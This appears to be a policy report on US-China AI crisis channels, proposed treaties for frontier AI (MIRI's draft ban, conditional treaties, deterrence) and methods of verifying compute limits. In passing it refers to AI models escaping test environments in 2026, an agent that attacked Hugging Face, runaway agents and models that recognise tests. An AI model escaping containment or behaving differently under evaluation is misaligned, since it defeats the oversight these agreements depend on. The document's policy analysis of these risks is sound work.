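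During the Six-Day War in June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. The message explained a movement that the Soviet Union could see and might have misread, which is close to what an AI warning would have to do. But Soviet forces could also watch where the aircraft went, while the purpose of an intrusion into a computer network is much harder to observe.

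The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with conduct as well as communication. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing one another so closely that some collided. The agreement required ships to keep clear of each other and use agreed signals, and it prohibited mock attacks such as aiming guns at the other side's vessels. Naval officers met each year to review complaints, usually in private. Dangerous encounters became less common, though better relations in the early 1970s probably helped too.

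| | 1963 hotline | 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement | US-China AI channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to report | Leaders decide | Collisions and other incidents at sea | Not public |
| Who handles messages | Operators on duty at all hours | Naval attachés | Not public |
| Main duty | Keep the line open and deliver messages promptly | Follow rules of conduct and exchange information | Warn promptly, according to Bessent |
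| Regular check | Hourly tests | Yearly meeting | None announced beyond the November exchange |

The record of crisis communication between Washington and Beijing is less encouraging. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, the US embassy spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who did not take its calls. The two defense ministries agreed to set up a hotline in 2008. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the senior White House official for Asia, said that the few times the Americans had used it, it had rung for hours in an empty room. China suspended several military channels in August 2022, after the speaker of the House visited Taiwan. It refused a call from the US defense secretary in February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

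One exception came in October 2020, when the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Mark Milley, reached his Chinese counterpart to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. But that call was planned and the two men knew each other, while the failures to make contact came in sudden crises. An official in Beijing may be unable to say anything until the leadership has agreed on a position. Some Chinese officials also suspect that crisis channels make the United States more willing to operate close to China's coast.

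China may have more reason to answer a call about AI. The known escapes of 2026 involved American models, so for now China is more likely to receive a useful warning than to give one. An incident caused by a Chinese model will be a better test of whether China answers. Monthly drills with invented incidents would show whether anyone answers, without requiring either government to reveal secrets.

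### Chips, distillation and the wish to lead

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. In 2026 the best chip Chinese companies could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, which Bessent described as second-tier. Few of them bought it. Lee said in May that the Chinese government had slowed earlier purchases because some officials feared dependence on American technology, although China's leading AI companies wanted the computing power.

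On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten the restrictions. The new measures extend to data centres in other countries where Chinese users rent American chips. The same day, a reporter in Beijing asked Mao Ning about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries. She replied that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive groups, according to China News Service.

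US export controls may help or hinder an agreement on limits. A larger lead could give American companies room to slow down. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced a slowdown in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. But a pause that kept China behind would look to Beijing like another export control. Asia Times (2026) found that Chinese commentators thought Washington had asked for the AI talks because it feared losing the race. They also expected further restrictions to speed up China's efforts to supply itself.

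The United States also objects to *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Asia Times had expected intellectual property protection to be a main subject of Xi's visit that month, but the Chinese list of results does not mention it.

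Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but the accused companies may have broken OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service. The dispute could easily spread to the incident channel. If the United States treated a large distillation campaign as an incident, Chinese officials would receive accusations of theft on the same line as warnings about runaway agents and might stop answering. Trade negotiators could handle the accusations instead.

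Both governments also say they want to lead. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). China's 2017 national AI plan set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. After Shenzhen, Bessent said American laboratories' technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He insisted that this competition did not affect the military understanding. He may be right about the narrowest version of that understanding, since letting software start a war would help neither side take the lead in AI, but a limit on training would affect the competition directly.

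### What rivals can share safely

Research on AI safety can help a competitor. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) considers whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. It concludes that cooperation may be suitable for methods of verifying an agreement and for shared protocols, meaning agreed procedures for tasks such as reporting an incident or keeping an agent inside a test environment.

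Verification methods and reporting procedures are well suited to talks between the United States and China. Both countries need to understand a verification method before they will trust it, so developing it together helps make it useful. A reporting procedure contains little that would help anyone train a stronger model. Researchers can work on both subjects with invented data or with models that are already public.

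Joint tests of dangerous abilities carry more risk. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may reveal which steps are hardest, and the results may show a rival how far a laboratory has advanced. Governments could share the test's outline, along with how to run it and report uncertainty, while each keeps its most sensitive questions private and runs them on its own models. This would make the results harder to compare.

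Cyber defence is a particularly difficult area for cooperation. In DigiChina's forum, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society suggested that Washington consider letting China benefit from advanced models for defensive purposes. China could then repair weaknesses in its infrastructure before criminals found them. But Chinese hackers could use the same weaknesses to attack foreign systems that had not yet been repaired. The United States could reduce that danger by disclosing a flaw only once a fix was ready, and to other countries at the same time. China would have to do the same with the flaws its own models find.

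## Proposed treaties and agencies for the most advanced AI

Researchers, campaigners and company heads have drafted agreements that would keep developers from building or releasing dangerous models, unlike warning channels, which alert governments after something has gone wrong. No government has adopted one of these agreements. The table compares eight designs.

| Design | Who is bound | What triggers a duty | Who enforces it | When it starts |
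|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency | States with frontier developers | A project above a set level of compute or ability | International inspectors | When enough states ratify |
| Joint laboratory | Members, who also ban rival projects | Work as advanced as the laboratory's own | Members' governments | When the laboratory opens |
| Certification of states | Governments that want to trade with members | Weak national rules on civilian AI | Members, by refusing trade | When enough large markets take part |
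| Red lines | All states | A listed use or behaviour | Left to governments | By the end of 2026 |
| Superintelligence ban | All states, led by the United States and China | Training above 10²² FLOP, or more than 16 powerful chips together | A technical body, both governments and, as a last resort, armed force | No date set |
| Conditional treaty | States that ratify | Compute brings audits, and a bad result brings a pause | A network of government institutes | Audits on ratification, a pause only if needed |
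| Amodei's pacing plan | Anthropic now, other companies by law later | Frontier development | Outside evaluators, then governments | September 2026 for Anthropic |
| Deterrence | Nobody signs anything | A rival's bid for superintelligence | Rival states, by sabotage | Already, according to its supporters |

### An agency, a laboratory or a certificate

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, including Sam Altman, suggested that superintelligence would eventually need something like the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency. Its inspectors could audit any project above a threshold and restrict how the developer deployed the model. António Guterres backed the idea of such an agency soon afterwards. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered a draft that borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Its main rule banned training with more than an agreed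 amount of compute.

One problem with using the IAEA as a model is that it mostly inspects states that have promised not to build bombs, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept only the inspections they choose. An AI agency would mainly have to inspect the two leading states, because most of the work that worries people takes place there. If it reported violations to the UN Security Council, as the IAEA does, either state could veto any response.

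Supporters of a joint laboratory point to CERN, the particle-physics centre that European governments founded in 1954. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that one secure international laboratory do all the most advanced AI work and that governments ban it everywhere else. The ban matters more than the laboratory, which would otherwise be one more competitor. But the ban would also give whoever controls the laboratory control of the technology. CERN avoids this problem because its physicists publish their results and a collider gives nobody power over other countries.

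*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes that governments regulate their own companies, while an international organisation certifies states whose rules on civilian AI meet a common standard. Certified states would refuse imports containing AI from uncertified states, and could also stop selling them chips. Civil aviation has a similar system, in which an international body audits national regulators and other countries can restrict airlines from a state with poor oversight.

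Certification gives a state a reason to join and doesn't require foreign inspectors inside companies. But a customs officer can't tell which model helped design a machine part, and few countries could realistically shut out American software, so certification would put pressure on small states long before the United States. It also leaves out military AI.

### Red lines by the end of 2026

CeSIA helped organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Maria Ressa announced at the UN in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including several Nobel laureates. They wanted the red lines in operation, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers gave examples of what to prohibit, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons or letting a system copy itself without permission, but left the final list to governments.

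Governments have no such agreement less than four weeks before the deadline. The closest is the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, which covers one of the examples and two of the states.

A short list of prohibitions is attractive because rivals can accept it without slowing their laboratories. But some of the prohibitions cover accidents. OpenAI, for example, never decided to attack Hugging Face. A useful ban on escaping models therefore has to regulate something the developer controls, such as the security of the test environment, and governments still have to negotiate thresholds and inspections.

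### A draft ban on superintelligence

The most complete draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose leaders expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI has that ability, so the draft limits things that inspectors can count.

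| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s together | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

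People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could permit larger training runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. The limits are still strict, since developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025.

The chip limit supports the compute limits by slowing anyone who cheats with a small undeclared cluster. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can do roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second. They would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

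Better algorithms would undo this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two thirds every year. After three years, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would need one twenty-seventh as much, and the same 16 chips could train it in 27 days. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training of general-purpose models, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips. Governments would have to monitor some of this work and ban the rest, including publishing or teaching it.

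Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. This monitoring would help against a large secret project, but much less against violations by a few people with a new idea and ordinary computers, which may matter most in the long run.

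The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. The Council could amend the agreement for every party, so other states would accept rules that two governments could rewrite. Either government could also block a surprise inspection of its own territory, because the Council must approve each one. This power resembles the veto that Bernard Baruch tried to remove in 1946. Scher and colleagues rely on the two countries' intelligence services to make up for blocked inspections.

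Enforcement would start with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, a party could sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb a data centre. The attacker would have to announce its target and the conditions for stopping, and other parties would promise not to retaliate. But the draft also allows attacks on states that never joined and so never made that promise.

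A party could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice and no surrender of reactors. A nuclear-armed state that had decided to leave would probably ignore the stricter terms. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which the United States and China install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips.

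The draft gives states 120 days after entry into force to declare and consolidate their chips, but it doesn't set a minimum number of ratifications for entry into force. It suggests proceeding in several stages, beginning with joint declarations and secure communication between Washington and Beijing, which is roughly where the two governments are now.

Even if the agreement worked, it could do serious harm. Governments might abuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be a worse concentration of power. That argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is fairly near and somebody could control it. The halt might also last for decades. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten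 years. If that is even partly right, many people would die because of a long halt unless the permitted medical systems could produce most of the same cures.

The draft also illustrates the sequencing problem, because the limits it proposed in November 2025 would probably no longer be enough. They assume that models already in use can't do much to advance AI research. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could, an agreement would have to police how people use them, which requires more intrusive checks. Ten months later, Amodei wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress drastically faster since the summer.

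### Limits that wait for evidence

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a conditional treaty that would let most development continue. Any training run above a compute threshold would trigger audits of the model and of the developer's security and risk management. An international network of government institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable.

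Governments can sign such a treaty without first agreeing on how close the danger is, which is a considerable advantage over the MIRI draft. A government that thinks the danger is remote expects to give up little by signing, because it expects never to face a pause, while one that thinks the danger is close gets a way to pause development.

The disadvantage is that the pause comes late. A developer whose model is close to a dangerous threshold has more to gain from continuing than ever, and its rivals have little time to respond if it does. The pause also depends on test results, and models are getting better at recognising tests. Scher and colleagues want the limit set well below the danger because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous ability. The existing institutes would also need the power to demand unreleased models.

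### Amodei's plan for a slower pace

Dario Amodei wants to slow AI progress without halting it. Under the plan in the September essay, a company would first act alone by giving outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so they could examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Companies in democratic countries would next agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

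Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. The July incident contributed to the change of mind. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, similar but more capable agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over AI research. By then Anthropic had started working with evaluators. Amodei still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, and wanted the United States to keep its export controls while seeking coordination with China.

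Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race. A leading company benefits when everyone slows down together. Evaluators with real access would be useful whatever Anthropic's motives, but a company can withdraw voluntary access, just as Anthropic dropped an earlier safety pledge in February. Legislation would solve that problem inside the United States.

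The international part is harder because the export controls would stay in place while China slowed down. For Amodei, one purpose of the plan is to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, so it is hard to see what China would get in return besides lower risk.

### Threatening to disable a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states can restrain one another before they have a treaty. They think a great power would sabotage a rival's project to develop AI that could overturn the military balance, at first secretly, then with open cyberattacks, and finally by bombing data centres. If every government expects this, all of them should be deterred from racing ahead. The paper calls this arrangement *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

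The clearest trigger is a recursion, the term *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) uses for AI systems doing AI research fully autonomously. Such a project would need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide or protect, and chips from a supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the nuclear comparison holds. A missile attack is unmistakable, whereas developers automate research gradually and no single step looks worth a war. Governments would also consider bombing a data centre far more outrageous than training a model, which they regard as normal business. A state considering sabotage also has to fear retaliation, since American policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

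Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would work by stopping the project, so it doesn't require the ability to retaliate after an attack or even proof of who was responsible. They also argue that a vague red line can deter. For example, nobody knows exactly which cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a military response, and no rival has tested this.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) explains that the scheme assumes rivals can detect and interrupt some stage of progress before superintelligence arrives. David Abecassis of MIRI doubts that a recursion would leave enough time, because it might last only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, but neither estimate can be tested until someone attempts a recursion.

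Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, raise a more basic problem. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or rivals successfully sabotage it, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to give up. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would still force the state to spend heavily on protection, and that other states could escalate. Escalation could make racing worse for a state than stopping, but it also brings the two sides closer to war.

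Whether a threat of sabotage is believable depends heavily on how likely the sabotage is to work. Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival reached superintelligence first, and attacking the rival's project carries a 10 percent chance of a war in which the state would lose 400. The expected loss from war is then 40. If the attack has a 50 percent chance of success, it prevents an expected loss of 50, so the threat is believable. If the rival moves its chips underground and the chance of success falls to 30 percent, the attack prevents an expected loss of only 30, and the rival can ignore the threat.

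*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, likewise concludes that stability requires that each side can see and sabotage the other's work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better cyber defences could leave missiles as the only credible threat. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protecting their AI projects in ways rivals would see as a drastic escalation.

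Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend nearly the opposite. They want to make American AI more resilient, drawing on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint. The history of multiple-warhead missiles supports the case for resilience in one respect, because vulnerable weapons give both sides a reason to strike first. But protecting laboratories also makes it easier for states to race.

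Deterrence and a treaty overlap. The MIRI draft permits the sabotage that deterrence relies on, but with an agreed red line and a review afterwards, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope that threats will eventually push states into accepting inspections. So far, the published results of the US-China talks set no red line of any kind. A threat that neither government has stated can do little to restrain the companies already automating their research.

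### How the ozone treaty brought states in

A treaty has to deal with states that would prefer to let others make the sacrifices. The Montreal Protocol is the best example of how to do this. In 1987, a country that stayed outside it could have kept making ozone-destroying chemicals, taken its competitors' customers and still benefited from other countries' cuts.

The negotiators used a *minimum-participation clause* to protect the first countries to join. The protocol would take effect only after at least 11 states, together accounting for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it, so no government had to restrict its own industry while most of the market was still unregulated.

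They also made it costly to stay out. From 1990 members had to refuse imports of the chemicals from non-members, and later restrictions covered products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A simple example shows why this can work. Suppose ten countries trade equally, trade with each partner is worth 1, joining a treaty costs 2 in lost business, and members trade only with members. When five have joined, an outsider loses 5 by staying out and 6 by joining (the 2 plus its trade with the four other outsiders), so it stays out. When six have joined, it loses 6 by staying out and 5 by joining, so it joins, and each new member gives the rest more reason to join. If the treaty takes effect only at the seventh ratification, no country has to bear the losses of membership while too few others have joined.

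Developing countries got ten extra years to meet the limits, but China and India still did not join. In 1990 members agreed to create a fund to pay the additional cost of switching to other chemicals. It started with $160 million for three years and would receive another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every UN member now belongs.

An AI treaty could use chips in much the same way. Under the MIRI draft, only members could own or run large clusters, and the technical body would normally refuse sales of AI chips to anyone else. Members could also offer poorer countries compute and access to good models, which many governments want more than limits. Cash payments are riskier, because a state might start a dangerous project so it could be paid to stop.

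The participation clause would need different numbers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in its sample and China about 15 percent. On those figures, the United States could satisfy a two-thirds rule alone. To ensure that neither country was bound without the other, the clause would have to require more than 85 percent. That would reassure both countries, but it would also let either one keep the treaty from entering into force, as has happened with the nuclear test ban.

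### A leader with little to gain

The leading country in the ozone negotiations, the United States, wanted a treaty out of self-interest, an advantage that no treaty clause can create. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that the protocol would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. Even if the United States had cut the chemicals alone, it would have gained about $1.4 trillion.

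An American president has no comparable estimate for AI. Trade measures would put limited pressure on the United States, which designs most of the chips and has most of the frontier developers. The strongest argument for joining is that a disaster would also hit the United States, and that its lead may be short. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Losing a six-month lead would matter little if AI improves steadily. But if AI can soon improve itself without human help, that lead might be decisive, and the United States would be most reluctant to join when the danger was greatest.

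Public opinion may give American politicians another reason. In a spring 2025 Gallup poll, 80 percent of American adults said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9 percent preferred developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. In October, the Future of Life Institute reported that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed.

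Gallup's result is the more useful of the two because Gallup does not campaign on the issue and its question included a downside, slower development. But "rules" could mean almost anything, and slower development sounds less painful than losing a lead to China. Neither question covered whether people would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres, which a president who signed the MIRI draft would have to defend.

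## How compliance with an AI agreement could be checked

Almost every scheme for checking limits on frontier AI relies on monitoring chips. A developer can copy a model or an algorithm in minutes, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised processors that are expensive, bulky and hard to make. States could start using some of the monitoring methods within months, but the methods that would reveal most about what the chips are doing are still prototypes.

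### Few suppliers, many chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe how concentrated the supply of advanced AI chips is:

| Stage | Suppliers |
|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) alone |
| Making the processors | TSMC (Taiwan) makes almost all of them |
| Packaging processors and memory together | TSMC, with no rival at comparable scale |
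| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |

Inspectors at a few plants could count nearly every new chip. Chips already in use are harder to track. Epoch AI, a research group whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them and attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

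Locating the chips is even harder. Epoch AI identified the buildings that house about 15 percent of them, though it looked only for large sites and relied on public sources. An inspectorate that could demand sales records should do much better.

### What a large training run needs

Suppose an agreement requires approval for any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. One Nvidia H100 chip, which delivers roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second in practice, would take about 8,000 years to reach that threshold. To reach it in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,000 such chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw about 45 megawatts.

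Newer chips make the same run smaller. The right-hand column uses round figures for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which many data centres run in 2026.

| | Older chip | 2026 chip |
|---|---|---|
| Useful FLOP per second | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Power per chip, with cooling | 1.4 kW | 2 kW |
| Chips needed for 90 days | 32,000 | 13,000 |
| Total power | 45 MW | 26 MW |

An outside observer could see the power lines, the substation and above all the cooling equipment, which distinguishes a data centre from a warehouse. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. Either version of this run would therefore be visible if it had its own building.

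A satellite would show a large AI campus but not whether its chips were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. A 2025 forum discussion, *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, predicted that the first one-gigawatt campuses for single AI companies would be finished in 2026. A campus of that size could hold 500,000 of the newer chips and complete the forbidden model's whole training run in less than two and a half days.

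### What inspectors have to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides checking compliance into four questions. Did the developer do the work it declared? Did that work follow the rules? Did the declared data centres do anything else? Does the state have data centres or large collections of chips that it hasn't declared?

A state that wants to cheat will look for whatever inspectors check least well, so a good method in one area can't make up for a gap in another, as nuclear inspectors discovered in Iraq in 1991.

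| Method | What it detects | Secrets at risk | Readiness in late 2026 | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Chips that leave declared sites | Who owns how much compute, and where | Feasible for new chips, difficult for old ones | Months for new chips, 1–2 years for old |
| Satellites and power meters | Large hidden sites, and perhaps large training runs | Little from satellites, patterns of work from meters | Satellites in use, power analysis in research | None for satellites, 1–2 years for meters |
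| On-site inspection | Undeclared or altered equipment | Layout, security and any classified work nearby | Well tested for nuclear sites, not for AI | 6–12 months |
| Re-running samples of training | False accounts of declared training | Weights, data and code | Research designs with unsolved problems | 2–4 years |
| Devices on or beside chips | Undeclared or forbidden work on known chips | Potentially everything the chips process | Existing security too weak, add-on devices in development | 2–4 years for add-ons, longer for new chips |
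| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that enough people know about | Whatever staff reveal beyond the agreed questions | Nearly ready | Months |

Baker and colleagues compare how ready the methods are but give no dates. The times in the table are rough estimates that assume governments have already agreed to cooperate and will pay for the work.

### Registers, satellites and meters

A chip register records each chip's owner and location from the factory until its destruction. Inspectors then visit a random sample to check that the chips are where their owners say. The records are sensitive because an enemy could use them as a list of targets, but they contain nothing that would help anyone build a better model. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

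Power meters might help show what kind of computing a site is doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate one step together, exchange results and begin the next, so their power use tends to rise and fall in a regular rhythm. The pattern is less regular during inference, when models answer users' requests. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a difficult case, in which one large training run shares a meter with many smaller training jobs that have weak rhythms. It compares this site with an otherwise identical one that runs inference in place of the large run.

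The total amount of power used is much less informative than how power use changes over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power monitoring alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Software that classifies workloads works well when the cloud company cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to fool it.

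*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes measurements of the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200 during training, inference and work unrelated to AI. In some recordings, the chip was supposed to be doing only inference but also did short episodes of training. Testing deception on real hardware is an advance on simulation, but a single chip on a test bench is still very different from a data centre whose owner controls the building and has a strong reason to cheat.

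### Inspectors in the building

On-site inspectors can count chips, look for hidden rooms and check that nobody has tampered with cameras or meters. The IAEA already compares nuclear plants with their declared designs, sometimes during construction, and the same practice would suit data centres.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that permanent inspectors, cameras and technical monitoring would together be enough to prevent violations at known sites. As a last resort, someone could cut the power to the whole building. They are probably right about the engineering, but they deliberately leave out law, commerce and sovereignty. A government whose hospitals and army depended on the site would be very reluctant to let foreigners decide when to switch it off.

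### Re-running samples of training

Much of the later work on checking training builds on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). In the design it proposes, software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights. The developer keeps enough records to prove which training run produced the snapshot. Governments also monitor the chip supply so that nobody can collect a large number of untracked chips. Ordinary consumer devices are exempt.

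To check the records, inspectors would choose a few short stretches of the training run at random. They would repeat each stretch from its starting saved weights, using the declared data and code, and check whether the result approximately matched the next saved weights. An exact match is unlikely because chips can round numbers slightly differently each time.

Checking a run by repeating parts of it takes little computing. Suppose a developer divides a run into 10,000 equal stretches and falsifies the records for 5 percent of them. If inspectors repeat 60 stretches chosen at random, they have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one false one, using 0.6 percent of the original compute. A developer might still construct false records that pass the test, which Baker and colleagues regard as one of the main unsolved problems.

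Re-running would also expose a company's most valuable secrets, including the weights. A possible solution is a small computing centre that both sides guard. The inspecting side supplies and secures the computers so that it can trust the results. The inspected side controls the outer room and lets out little more than a "pass" or "fail". The British AI Security Institute has tried a related idea on a small scale, using chips' security features to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

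An honest account of one run doesn't rule out another that nobody declared, so inspectors also have to add up all the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done. The one-gigawatt campus in the example can do about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, so even a 3 percent measurement error would be larger than the entire 10²⁶ FLOP run.

### Chips that report on themselves

Features built into AI chips could make compliance much easier to check. Many advanced chips already have *secure boot*, which is meant to ensure that only approved control software runs. Stronger versions could let a chip sign a record of its work or refuse to run without a current licence. These features would give inspectors a fuller view than any other method, but licensing would also let whoever issues the licences shut down another country's AI.

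Existing chips are probably not secure enough. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security features. If the flaw is in the hardware, the owner usually has to replace the chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world now has five times that many frontier chips. The United States and China would also each have to trust hardware that the other might have designed or altered.

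Separate devices avoid some of these problems because engineers can keep them simple and attach them to chips already in use. One type, a network tap, copies some of the data that chips exchange so inspectors can compare it with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust. This would remove a major obstacle, but inspectors would still need other tools to interpret the recording.

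Accurate checks might require a device for every chip, which would mean millions of devices. Research funding has been small for a task of that size. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one prominent family of designs, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for chip-based methods after announcements in 2025.

### People who might talk

Whistleblower programmes need no new hardware and can help with all four questions. Employees would meet inspectors regularly and in private, so that an employer couldn't tell who had reported something. The employees could see parts of the company's declarations and say whether they were true. Rewards and protection from retaliation would encourage them to speak, and an agreed list of questions would limit what they revealed.

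Staff could report violations, and a larger team makes a report more likely. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini. If each person had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent for a team of 287 but 26 percent for a team of 30. The chances would be lower in a secret state project, because a government can choose loyal staff and threaten all of them at once. Teams may also shrink as AI takes over more of the research.

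Intelligence agencies can look for the same evidence without permission, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. But a government may not want to reveal how it obtained the evidence, which makes it harder to convince other states.

### Chips outside the system and scattered training

Smuggled chips are most dangerous at the start of an agreement, when nobody has a complete list of existing chips. A secret project that needs 13,000 chips would use less than 0.1 percent of the world's stock. A register makes new chips harder to divert, and a state can use its export controls to start one, because sellers already have to know their customers.

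Checking domestically made chips would require inspectors in the factories of every country that makes them, including China. Koopmanschap and Barten think frontier AI chips can't currently be made in secret because the factories are too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for some years. If a violator needed fewer or simpler chips, a secret factory would become more practical, but small hidden data centres would escape detection before then.

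Developers are getting better at training one model across many smaller sites. This makes satellites and power meters less effective at detecting training, but registers and whistleblowers should still work. Training across thousands of ordinary consumer devices would defeat most chip-based methods. Baker and colleagues think it would probably involve many accomplices, which would give whistleblowers more chances to expose it.

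### How long a compute threshold lasts

A more general problem is that a developer can reach the same ability with less compute each year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8 months. This was their central estimate, with a plausible range of about 5 to 14 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, compares it with other estimates of 6 and 7½ months.

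At these rates, training a model that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP would become much easier within three years. The table still uses the older chip and the 90-day run.

| Compute needed halves every | FLOP needed after 3 years | Chips | Power | Time until power falls below 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 7 × 10²³ | 220 | 0.3 MW | 11 months |
| 8 months | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1,400 | 2 MW | 17 months |
| 14 months | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 | 8 MW | 30 months |

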